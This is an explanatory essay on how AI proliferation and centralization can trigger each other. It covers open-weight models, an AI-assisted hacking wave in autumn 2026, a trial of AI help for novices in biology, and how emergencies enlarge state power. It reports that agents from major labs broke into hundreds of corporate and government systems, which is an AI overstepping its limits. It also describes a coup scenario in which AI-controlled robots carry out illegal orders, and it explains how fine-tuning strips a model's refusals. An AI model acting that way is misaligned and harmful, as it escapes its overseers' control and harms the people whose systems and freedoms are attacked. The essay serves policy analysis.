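# How AI proliferation disasters and AI centralization can each trigger the other

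## The two dangers and the claim that they are linked

Proliferation and centralization are two dangers of powerful AI. Proliferation is the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to many actors, whether developers release them, thieves steal them or rivals copy them. Centralization is the concentration of advanced AI, or of authority over it, in one or a few governments or companies. Some writers claim that each can cause the other. A disaster caused with freely available AI could frighten a government into taking control of the technology and keeping it, and a tightly held AI project could lose its secrets to thieves or imitators. Policy debates usually treat the two dangers as a tradeoff instead, in which guarding against one means accepting more of the other.

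### Open and closed models

Much of the argument depends on the fact that an AI model is a file containing an enormous set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts. But copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model.

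A developer can keep a model's weights private or publish them. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, users send requests to a company's server, and the company can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or fix a flaw for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, anyone can download the weights and run, study or modify the model on their own machines. People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are, since most developers publish the weights but not the training code and data.

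Nobody can undo the release of a downloadable model. Taking it off a hosting site will stop casual users, but copies survive on private disks and other sites, and a determined person will find one. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters to catch what gets through, but someone running a model at home can leave out the filters and retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing.

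*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that distinguish published weights. Three are the reasons people want such models: wider access, easier customization, and the ability to run and adapt the model locally. The other two are that the developer can neither withdraw access nor see what users are doing. The benefits are hard to separate from the developer's loss of control, because a clinic that wants to keep patient records on its own computers and an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring both benefit from running the model where the developer can't see it.

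### What people fear from each

People who worry about proliferation fear that attackers will gain abilities that only a few experts and governments used to have. Suleyman and Bhaskar's 2023 book *The Coming Wave* gives an example from biology. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, recalls a university seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor explained that a machine for printing custom DNA cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, fitted on a garage bench, and could be operated by someone with graduate-level training in biology or enough online study. The professor concluded that a single person probably already "has the capacity to kill a billion people".

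Others in the room protested that such pathogens must be hard to make and that controls must exist. Suleyman treats this as denial, but the objection has some merit. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay of July 2026, points out that a biological attacker also has to obtain materials, manufacture the weapon and distribute it without anyone noticing, and that such attacks are very rare. The essay also says that information is potentially a bigger limit on bioweapons than on chemical or nuclear weapons. An open-weight model good enough to coach a novice would remove much of that limit, and no company would see the novice's questions.

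In hacking, the spread is already measurable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took them to mean that nobody could any longer confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. (Mythos is a model from the company Anthropic, and its announcement had drawn wide attention to AI hacking.)

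Centralization raises the opposite worry, that a small group could hold power nobody can check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI research group Forethought, points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Their ability to refuse spreads power through a society, and AI that does their jobs would take that check away.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival country is rising, and military officials hurry to buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict. He later gives an illegal order, and in some circumstances the robots carry it out. Like the seminar's garage pandemic, this scenario is a forecast, because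 it assumes AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers.

### The usual framing

Considered together, these fears make AI policy look like a tradeoff between openness and control. More openness lets more people build with AI, study it and hold their own against large institutions, but it also gives more attackers access. More control means fewer attackers get access, but it gives those in control an advantage over everyone else. On this view, any policy has to strike a balance between the two, and the dispute is about where.

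The July 2026 essay calls this axis "control vs. distribution". In the essay, control includes restricted access to the best models, secrecy about AI research and limits on open models, while distribution includes wide access and transparency about how governments and laboratories use AI. The essay warns that a measure that helps against one danger may make another worse, and that neither extreme is likely to end well. Forethought accepts a similar tradeoff when it advises governments to avoid a single centralized AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

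Others think a single scale from open to closed is too simple. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if their weights were closed. If so, the right choice could differ from model to model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares how several governments treat open-weight models, rejects the binary choice between open and closed altogether.

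Even these refinements assume that a country keeps the openness or control it chose, with more misuse as the drawback of openness and an overly powerful government or company as the drawback of control. On the linked view, either choice, if it goes badly enough, can lead to the outcome its supporters were trying to avoid.

### The two chains

The first chain begins when developers publish the weights of a model capable enough to be dangerous. Someone uses the model to cause a misuse disaster, meaning large-scale harm that people inflict deliberately with the help of AI. The government responds with emergency powers. It might ban further releases, take over the leading laboratories or monitor what people do with their computers. The result is lasting control, in which the government keeps its centralized authority over AI after the emergency has passed. A society that started with open AI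 ends up with centralized control without ever having deliberately chosen it.

Supporters of openness can make this argument as readily as its critics. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, credits open-weight models with expanding access and driving innovation, then warns that a single misuse "could end openness altogether".

The second chain starts with centralization. When a government or company gathers the best AI into one project, or simply keeps its models closed, everyone shut out has a reason to want the same capabilities. Those capabilities can then spread to people the developer meant to exclude. Someone may steal the weights, or an insider may leak them. Outsiders can also copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities. An ordinary customer account may be enough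 for that. Or they can replicate it by independently building a comparable model, which takes money, skill and a motive but no access to the original.

The theft of a model's weights could be worse than a planned release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, someone holding stolen weights could strip the safeguards from the most capable models, and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a company. As of December 2025, though, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed.

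The chains can also form a loop, because lasting control is a form of centralization and the first chain began with proliferation. A scenario in the July 2026 essay follows much of this loop. Job losses have already turned the public against AI when a terrorist group uses it in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and withholds all new models from general use, so the best systems are used only inside the laboratories and for national security. Rumours about them spread, and China, until then a source of open models, turns to a secret programme of its own. Each side is driven by fear of the other, until one thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

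The author offers this as a rough sketch of one way things could go wrong. It fits the first chain better than the second, because closure in the story leads to a second closed project. That gives one more government powerful AI, which is very different from making it available to anyone who wants it.

### Where the claim comes from

Suleyman and Bhaskar call the problem "the dilemma", which their glossary defines as the growing likelihood that both new technologies and their absence will lead to catastrophic or dystopian outcomes. They see a narrow path between "techno-authoritarian dystopia" and "openness-induced catastrophe", and it gets harder to follow as the technology becomes cheaper and more powerful.

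Suleyman and Bhaskar make the causal claim in the same passage, predicting that some countries will react to the possibility of catastrophe with a high-tech authoritarianism meant to slow the spread of these new powers. This could end with everyone under constant surveillance. On this version, fear of an attack is enough, even if none happens. They also argue that control tends to fail because almost every foundational technology in history has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. If so, a closed project would eventually lose its monopoly even if it provoked nobody.

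Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that an actual AI disaster could lead to centralization. Their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) is mostly about incentives: if AI does the work that states and companies now need people for, the powerful lose their reason to invest in people. They think the most likely way for this to happen is for AI to be locked down in a few hands. They are alarmed by proposals for a global authority that could forbid training new models, a single national AI project, and the universal surveillance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in his "vulnerable world" argument. Such policies are "politically infeasible today", they write, but "would be unlocked following some kinds of AI warning shots", meaning AI-caused harms, short of the worst, that alert society to greater dangers. Once governments enact the policies, Drago and Laine expect centralization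 to follow and authoritarianism to become easier.

The best-known statement of the first chain, in which disaster leads to centralization, covers only "some kinds" of warning shot. A footnote sorts warning shots into five types, and only two clearly lead to centralizing policies: a major attack that a person carries out with AI, and a catastrophe that an AI system causes, or is caught trying to cause, on its own. According to the footnote, a small incident would probably change little, and an apparent malfunction would probably change nothing. If the catastrophe came from a rival country, the government would probably respond by speeding up its own AI development. The same source's objection to a centralized project is mainly to the people who would run it. The idea that such a project might lose its secrets comes more from writing about security.

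### What each chain needs

A chain of events is less likely than any single step in it. If a chain has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a one in three chance of happening. At 60 percent per step, the chance falls to about one in thirteen. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, but the way they multiply is a reason to examine each step separately.

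For open models to end in lasting control:

1. The open model has to make a difference. Attackers must get from it something that they could not get from existing models, a textbook or a closed model that they have tricked into helping.
2. Someone has to use it, and do enough harm to frighten a country.
3. People have to blame AI. Drago and Laine concede that after an engineered pandemic, AI's part in it might stay unclear for years.
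4. The government has to respond by centralizing. It could instead prosecute the culprits, write narrow rules, protect the likely targets or race ahead.
5. The new powers have to outlast the emergency.

For a concentrated or closed project to end in proliferation:

1. The project has to hold something that outsiders cannot easily get elsewhere. Where open models trail by only a few months, a thief gains only a few months.
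2. Someone has to get it out, by theft, leak or copying.
3. It has to work in its new home. Stolen weights need a great deal of hardware, and a distilled model acquires only some of the original's abilities.
4. It has to travel further. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, and then the capability has spread to just one more state.
5. The concentration has to be part of the cause. Publishing the same weights would have given them to everyone on the first day, so a theft does not show that openness would have been safer. The harder comparison is with several competing companies that each guard a model of their own, which would give thieves more places to try and perhaps less to gain from any one of them.

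## How openly available models could lead to a disaster

A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model, and open-weight models catch up some months later. In hacking, AISI put the delay at four to seven months. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built. The test had no planted flaw for the models to find. If the delay holds, people will be able to download a model with comparable ability around the middle of 2027.

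People who download an open model will also be able to remove its safeguards. Companies screen a closed model's requests and answers with filters called classifiers, which run on the companies' servers and aren't included in a download. A model's trained refusals are included because they are stored in its weights, but a modest amount of further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove them. The essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* adds that many companies put few guardrails into their open models to begin with.

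Some researchers are trying to build an open model that would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning, which would block this path to disaster. Casper wrote in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that open models are probably the most important place to apply research on safeguards.

How much the attacker then has to do depends on the weapon. In hacking, the model can do much of the work itself, since everything happens on computers, but in biology it mostly advises a person who still has to obtain materials and handle living cells.

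### The hacking wave of autumn 2026

In July 2026 a developer published ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, which normally means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. The operator gives ARTEX a goal and connects it to a separate language model, which splits the goal into steps, runs hacking tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, often against many targets at once. Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

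Attackers stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI alert reproduced in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). A group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX to attack customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier, and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of their cloud systems. In several cases it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026) reports that another China-based group, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days and planted malware at nine of them.

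On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Alexander Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.) The warning names no victims and gives no count. CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

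The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that a typical hacker lacked. CISA likewise said the attackers used familiar methods against familiar flaws, only faster and against more organisations at once. The FBI goes a little further and says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations. That would matter more for proliferation than speed alone, but the two best-documented groups were already capable state-linked hackers, and human operators still chose the targets.

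### How much of the wave came from open models

The public evidence doesn't show how many of the attackers used open models. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks to free hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", without separating the two. Those resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models that run on a company's own servers, so the company could in principle notice and cut off the access.

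Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, argues that the ARTEX campaigns ran on mid-tier open-weight models, and that closing accounts no longer stops attackers who run such models on their own machines. The evidence is more mixed for Vapor Panda, a group that used DeepSeek and another commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access through its own servers, so the group's use of DeepSeek doesn't show that it ran the model on its own machines.

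Open software's contribution is easier to show. ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse. A later count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but the removal failed to stop the spread. Open weights can also keep spreading after their developer withdraws them. But a ban on open-weight models would have left ARTEX in circulation, and its users could have connected it to a closed model instead.

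### What novices can do in a laboratory

The hacking wave shows attackers using AI in real attacks, but for biological weapons the evidence comes from experiments, and the largest one found little effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and all with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made carried a fluorescent protein and was not dangerous. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the ordinary internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched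 off.

The main outcome was how many people finished the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to about 2.6 times that rate.

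There were also signs that AI helped modestly. Of the people with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. They had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

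The results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. One explanation for the gap is that much laboratory skill is hard to put into words. Keeping a cell culture sterile, or seeing at a glance that it is dying, may be easier to learn from a video than from chatting with an AI.

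This is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The trial's newest models date from August 2025, and if open models trail closed ones by months in biology, as they do in hacking, anyone can already download something as good. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer of the sequence errors that held their participants back, and that people are getting better at using AI. They advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. However, some things were easier for participants than they would be for an attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one working project.

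According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

### What a first major attack might look like

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, explains in advance how specific mistakes by AI developers, the distributors who make models available, and governments could contribute to such an attack. It offers two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

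They define "major" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper said they chose these figures because some AI laws use similar ones to define a critical incident. A hacking campaign could therefore qualify through financial damage alone.

Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This prediction is fairly safe because it rules out little except a well-guarded closed model. It also doesn't settle whether publishing weights would be to blame. If terrorists got help from a careless company's closed model, the disaster would not be evidence against openness, although a frightened government might restrict open models anyway.

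The first attack might also involve no exotic weapon. Juelich (2026), a co-author of the Belfer study, reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, already uses AI in its fighting and daily operations. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. On that view, AI would make existing groups somewhat better at what they already do, and no single attack would stand out as the one that AI made possible.

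### The case that ordinary defences are enough

Many security professionals think the talk of catastrophe goes beyond the evidence. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports the views of several. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the year's AI hacking incidents seriously but thinks people are using them as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, dismissed a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of AI agents might soon take over the whole internet. Martin objected that the warning came with no explanation of how the swarm would survive or escape the police.

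Those two were mainly answering fears about AI that acts on its own. So was Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, who wants companies to monitor their agents and limit what the agents can do. But a company can't monitor an attacker who runs an open model at home. The NCSC's evidence is more relevant to misuse. The agency says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and current tools are noisy, which makes them easy to detect. Defenders also have AI. In early November, Alexander Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

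This is a good argument about what a careful organisation can achieve, but many organisations are not careful, and AI helps attackers find their mistakes sooner. The NCSC itself gives the example of a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an attacker can now find in minutes. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

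The argument also doesn't apply to biology. The NCSC now advises installing security fixes within hours, but no one can protect a population from a new virus that quickly.

### From many small harms to a national crisis

Most of the damage reported in the autumn was stolen data and unauthorised access. This is serious for the victims, but a country can endure a lot of it without declaring an emergency. The harm would have to be larger, more visible and clearly caused by AI to become a national crisis.

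With automation, a single operator can already attack hundreds of organisations in a fortnight. The same effort aimed at power or water companies could do far more harm than stealing bank records. The NCSC predicts in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years.

Even an attack on a very prominent target can go unnoticed by the public. US officials have linked ARTEX to breaches of CIA and FBI systems (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Ordinary people would notice a week without electricity themselves, but they would learn of these breaches only from the news.

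Blaming AI for an attack may be the hardest part. People first have to know that an attack took place. A few weeks before the FBI's December warning, outages hit Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies, and officials attributed most of them to technical faults, as Skinner notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Investigators then have to find signs of AI. In the South Korean cases they were lucky, because the hackers had left ARTEX configuration files and session histories on the hackers' own servers. Showing that the model was open takes further evidence, which a careful attacker might not leave.

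The public may not wait for proof that attackers used an open model, because many people already have reason to distrust AI in general. During 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems without any terrorist's involvement. Breaking Defense (2026) published a warning that a major attack could lead to compulsory surveillance and limits on the distribution of models. A government could impose either without proof that an open model was used.

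## How emergencies enlarge state power, and why it may not shrink back

Surveillance or limits on releasing models would not amount to lasting control if the government dropped them once the danger had passed. In the 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why governments often keep such measures. Higgs argued that the US government's power grew in the twentieth century largely in bursts, during the two world wars and the Great Depression. After each crisis the government gave up only some of the power it had gained, so it entered the next crisis with more than it had before the last. Higgs called this pattern a ratchet.

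### The five phases

Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, divides a crisis episode into normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. The "true size" of government, which combines its size, scope and power, changes over these phases. Higgs compares it with the path government would have followed without the crisis.

Suppose an index of government's true size stands at 100 and normally grows by 2 percent a year. A crisis drives it up to 150, and five years after the start it has fallen back to 120. Without the crisis it would have reached about 110, so the ratchet has added ten points. If it had fallen to 110, there would be no ratchet, even though government would be larger than when the crisis began. There would also be no ratchet if the two paths met later, because the crisis would have had only a temporary effect. Nobody has such an index,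 so Higgs relies on cruder measures and the history of particular agencies, laws and court decisions.

In normal times, most proposals for a large new government power fail because organised groups oppose them. Their supporters keep refining and publicising them anyway, since they know a crisis will improve the proposals' chances.

State power starts to expand when frightened people demand that the government "do something". Few of them have a particular measure in mind, so officials turn to existing proposals. The Justice Department had long sought most of what went into the Patriot Act of 2001, and farm lobbies had long sought the subsidies in the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933. Groups that usually block one another's plans let them all pass. Speed matters more than deliberation, and this favours the president and the people around him.

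This explains why government does more in a crisis, but not why it takes new kinds of power instead of just spending more. Higgs's 1985 article *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* argues that the new powers hide costs. A government at war could hire soldiers at market wages and raise taxes to pay them, but voters would see the price of the war. If it drafts soldiers at low pay and makes factories fill its orders first, much of the cost falls on the soldiers and factory owners and never appears in a tax bill, so people tolerate the policy for longer.

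Restrictions on AI would have the same attraction. A ban on publishing model weights would cost the treasury almost nothing. The companies, researchers and clinics that would have used the models would bear the loss, many of them without ever knowing what they had missed.

During the maturity stage, officials adjust the new programmes to make them work, and the public gets used to them. Higgs remembers that young men in the 1950s saw the military draft much as they saw being hit by a drunk driver, as something bad that sometimes happened.

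Governments start to cut emergency programmes when the crisis fades and people want their old lives back. By then each programme is defended by the officials who run it, the legislators who oversee and fund it, and the businesses that profit from it. These defenders would lose more from cuts than any ordinary taxpayer would gain, and people fight harder to keep a benefit than they fought to get it. They can save a programme by giving it a new purpose. The War Finance Corporation, which had steered money to essential industries during the First World War, later financed American exports. The agency that had built wartime merchant ships became a government shipping line.

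Higgs also counts the US armed forces after 1945, whose leaders used the Soviet Union as a reason not to shrink them to their pre-war size. That example is weaker, because anyone who thinks the Soviet threat was serious will see this as a response to a new danger rather than an excuse for keeping old budgets.

Some emergency institutions outlast the emergency. A federal energy office that President Nixon created during the 1973 oil crisis had become the Department of Energy by 1977. But Higgs thinks the most important lasting change is in people's beliefs. If they think the government handled the crisis well, they will trust it with more power next time, and the old warnings about where that might lead will seem exaggerated.

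Beliefs also matter at the start of the process. According to the Mercatus Center's *The Research Program of Robert Higgs*, a crisis in this theory makes government permanently larger only if the public is already inclined to look to government for rescue, as Higgs thinks Americans have been since the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century. A public that distrusted the state more might refuse the new powers or insist that government give them up afterward. This condition makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because one can explain either outcome afterward by saying that the public was or wasn't receptive. A fair test would have to measure beliefs before the crisis.

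### The displacement effect

An older theory relies on public spending, which is easier to measure. In *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, Peacock and Wiseman (1961) charted British public spending per person, adjusted for inflation. It peaked in each world war and then settled on a plateau higher than the one before, a pattern they called the displacement effect. In *Government Expenditure by Economic and Functional Categories*, Peacock and Wiseman (1961) found that neither spending on the wars themselves nor the continuing costs they left behind fully explained this effect.

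Their explanation is that in peacetime a government can spend only about as much as people will tolerate paying in taxes, and that limit moves slowly. The Fraser Institute's *Pandemics, social upheaval and government spending* describes how social upheaval shifts this limit. People accept wartime tax rates they would have rejected before, and when the war ends the government finds other uses for some of the money.

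The evidence that emergencies cause lasting increases in government spending is mixed. British figures going back to 1836 show four sudden shifts in spending as a share of the economy, but only two coincide with major upheavals. *In war as well as in peace* objects that the theory leaves out the steady growth of spending in peacetime.

For AI, spending is also the wrong measure of state power. With a few hundred officials and a small budget, a government could require a licence for every large training run. That would barely change the spending Peacock and Wiseman charted, but it would greatly increase what Higgs means by the true size of government.

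### States of emergency and democratic decline

Both theories grew out of the history of one or two countries. Political scientists have since compared many countries, usually by studying what happens to democracies after their governments declare a state of emergency, which lets the executive bypass some of the usual limits on its power. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

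Lührmann and Rooney had explained their method a year earlier in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). Using data from V-Dem, a research project that collects the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts, they found 54 cases in which a democracy had declined substantially or broken down. They matched these cases with records of declared emergencies and allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

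The 75 percent is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, the chance under an emergency would be 3.5 percent, so most emergencies would still pass without serious damage. The estimate depends on how the analysis is done, since the first version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put it at 59 percent.

A harder problem is that leaders choose when to declare an emergency. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts and the press may declare one as a convenient way to do it, and then the emergency is partly a sign of democratic decline. Lührmann and Rooney recognised this in the first version of their paper, which compares an emergency to a fever, a symptom that a democracy is already ill and one that may make the illness worse.

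The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* contains examples of both. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the constitution's emergency provisions early in its rule and has kept the country under one emergency or another since 2015, so the intention to expand its power seems to have come before the emergencies. In Turkey, President Erdoğan's party had been tightening its hold on the courts and the media for years before a failed coup in 2016. Under the emergency that followed, the government carried out mass purges and moved the country to a presidential system while restricting political activity. The emergency very likely contributed to a democratic decline that had already begun. The institute chose five countries where democracy had declined, so its study can't show how often emergencies end this way.

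Studying natural disasters partly avoids the problem, because leaders cannot cause an earthquake. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compared emergencies in established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over man-made events at home, but not with those declared over natural disasters. This suggests that emergency powers do little harm by themselves and that the politics around them matters more. Peltz also found less abuse where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

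A misuse disaster would be man-made and would give the government an enemy to pursue, so the closest evidence concerns terrorism. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) studied 79 countries and found that more terrorist incidents made a state of emergency more likely, and that repression generally rose substantially once a government had declared one. It also found that governments declare fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because voters dislike them.

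Legal limits help only if governments obey them. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Governments that needed a second legislative chamber's approval also broke them more often, perhaps because stricter rules are easier to break.

A government may not need to declare an emergency to expand its power. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy and tentatively concludes that emergency powers are not the most likely one. It puts more weight on the security agencies that states build in response and on the damage terrorism does to democratic politics. A state could similarly gain lasting control of AI through an ordinary law and a new office with a permanent staff. Studies that count only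 declared emergencies would not include such a case.

### The case against the ratchet

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think this idea is mistaken. In *Accommodating emergencies* (2003), they criticize the civil libertarian version, in which each emergency leaves the executive stronger and constitutional rights weaker. They argue that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets power rise but stops it from falling. In their view, voters and legislators who can grant a power can also take it away, and if they know that emergency powers tend to stick, they should take that into account before granting them. The theory therefore has to assume that people are foolish in a particular way.

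They also question the historical pattern. The American presidency has grown stronger, but new technology and a larger population could explain this even without emergencies. Individual rights have also expanded over the same period and through the same wars.

In Higgs's account of retrenchment, an emergency programme can outlast the emergency because officials, legislators and businesses defend it. Voters may reasonably decide that fighting over an obscure agency isn't worth the trouble.

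The point about long-term trends is harder to answer. Higgs doesn't claim that all government growth comes from crises, and the comparison with the earlier trend is meant to separate growth caused by crises from the rest. But nobody can observe how government would have developed without the world wars. Similarly, if AI were under tight central control ten years after a disaster, some of that control might have come anyway, because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model and governments take an interest in any technology with military uses.

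In *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004), the constitutional lawyer Mark Tushnet replied to Posner and Vermeule. He proposed a different mechanism, in which an emergency loosens the political constraints on leaders and lets them enact policies they already wanted. Posner and Vermeule's *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004) agrees, but argues that the results are often good. It credits the Civil War with the end of slavery, and the Depression with social security and labour regulation.

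Posner and Vermeule's defence of emergencies is reasonable, but they concede a good deal to Higgs, since social security is a crisis programme that became permanent. They show that a change can last because people value it, so a surviving power is not necessarily an abuse. Some controls on AI might deserve to survive. Vermeule (2008) later asked whether executives receive more new authority in an emergency than rational legislators would give them.

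Emergency powers do sometimes recede. The United States drafted soldiers in the First World War but had no conscription from 1919 to 1939. Indira Gandhi's government in India declared an emergency in 1975 and amended the constitution to limit the courts' power to review such declarations. Voters removed Gandhi in 1977, and the amendment was reversed. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, but crowds, parliamentary staff and hesitant soldiers stopped it within a night, and the president later lost office.

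In each of these countries the burden was obvious and fell on people who could resist it. But the American draft returned in 1940, already familiar from the earlier one. Reviving a lapsed power can be easier than creating a new one, which is one reason some scholars worry more about a series of attacks than a single one. Ackerman (2004) warned that four or five attacks on the scale of September 11 over half a century would be enough to devastate civil liberties by 2050.

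### What a government could do about AI at once

A US president who wanted to control AI after a disaster would not have to wait for Congress. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritize government orders and provide information. Congress passed this emergency power in 1950 for the Korean War and has kept renewing it long after the war ended. In 2023, President Biden used it in an executive order that made developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which shows that a power over AI can also disappear quickly when it has few defenders.

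The government can also use export controls, which cover weapons and commercial goods with military uses, and can reach chips, software and technical knowledge. According to Anton Leicht's *Locked Down*, a summer 2026 essay on US AI policy, the administration used export controls that year to take an Anthropic model off the market. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can also block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use this power to keep foreign models out of American companies, but the law exempts "informational materials", and a court might decide that published model weights qualify.

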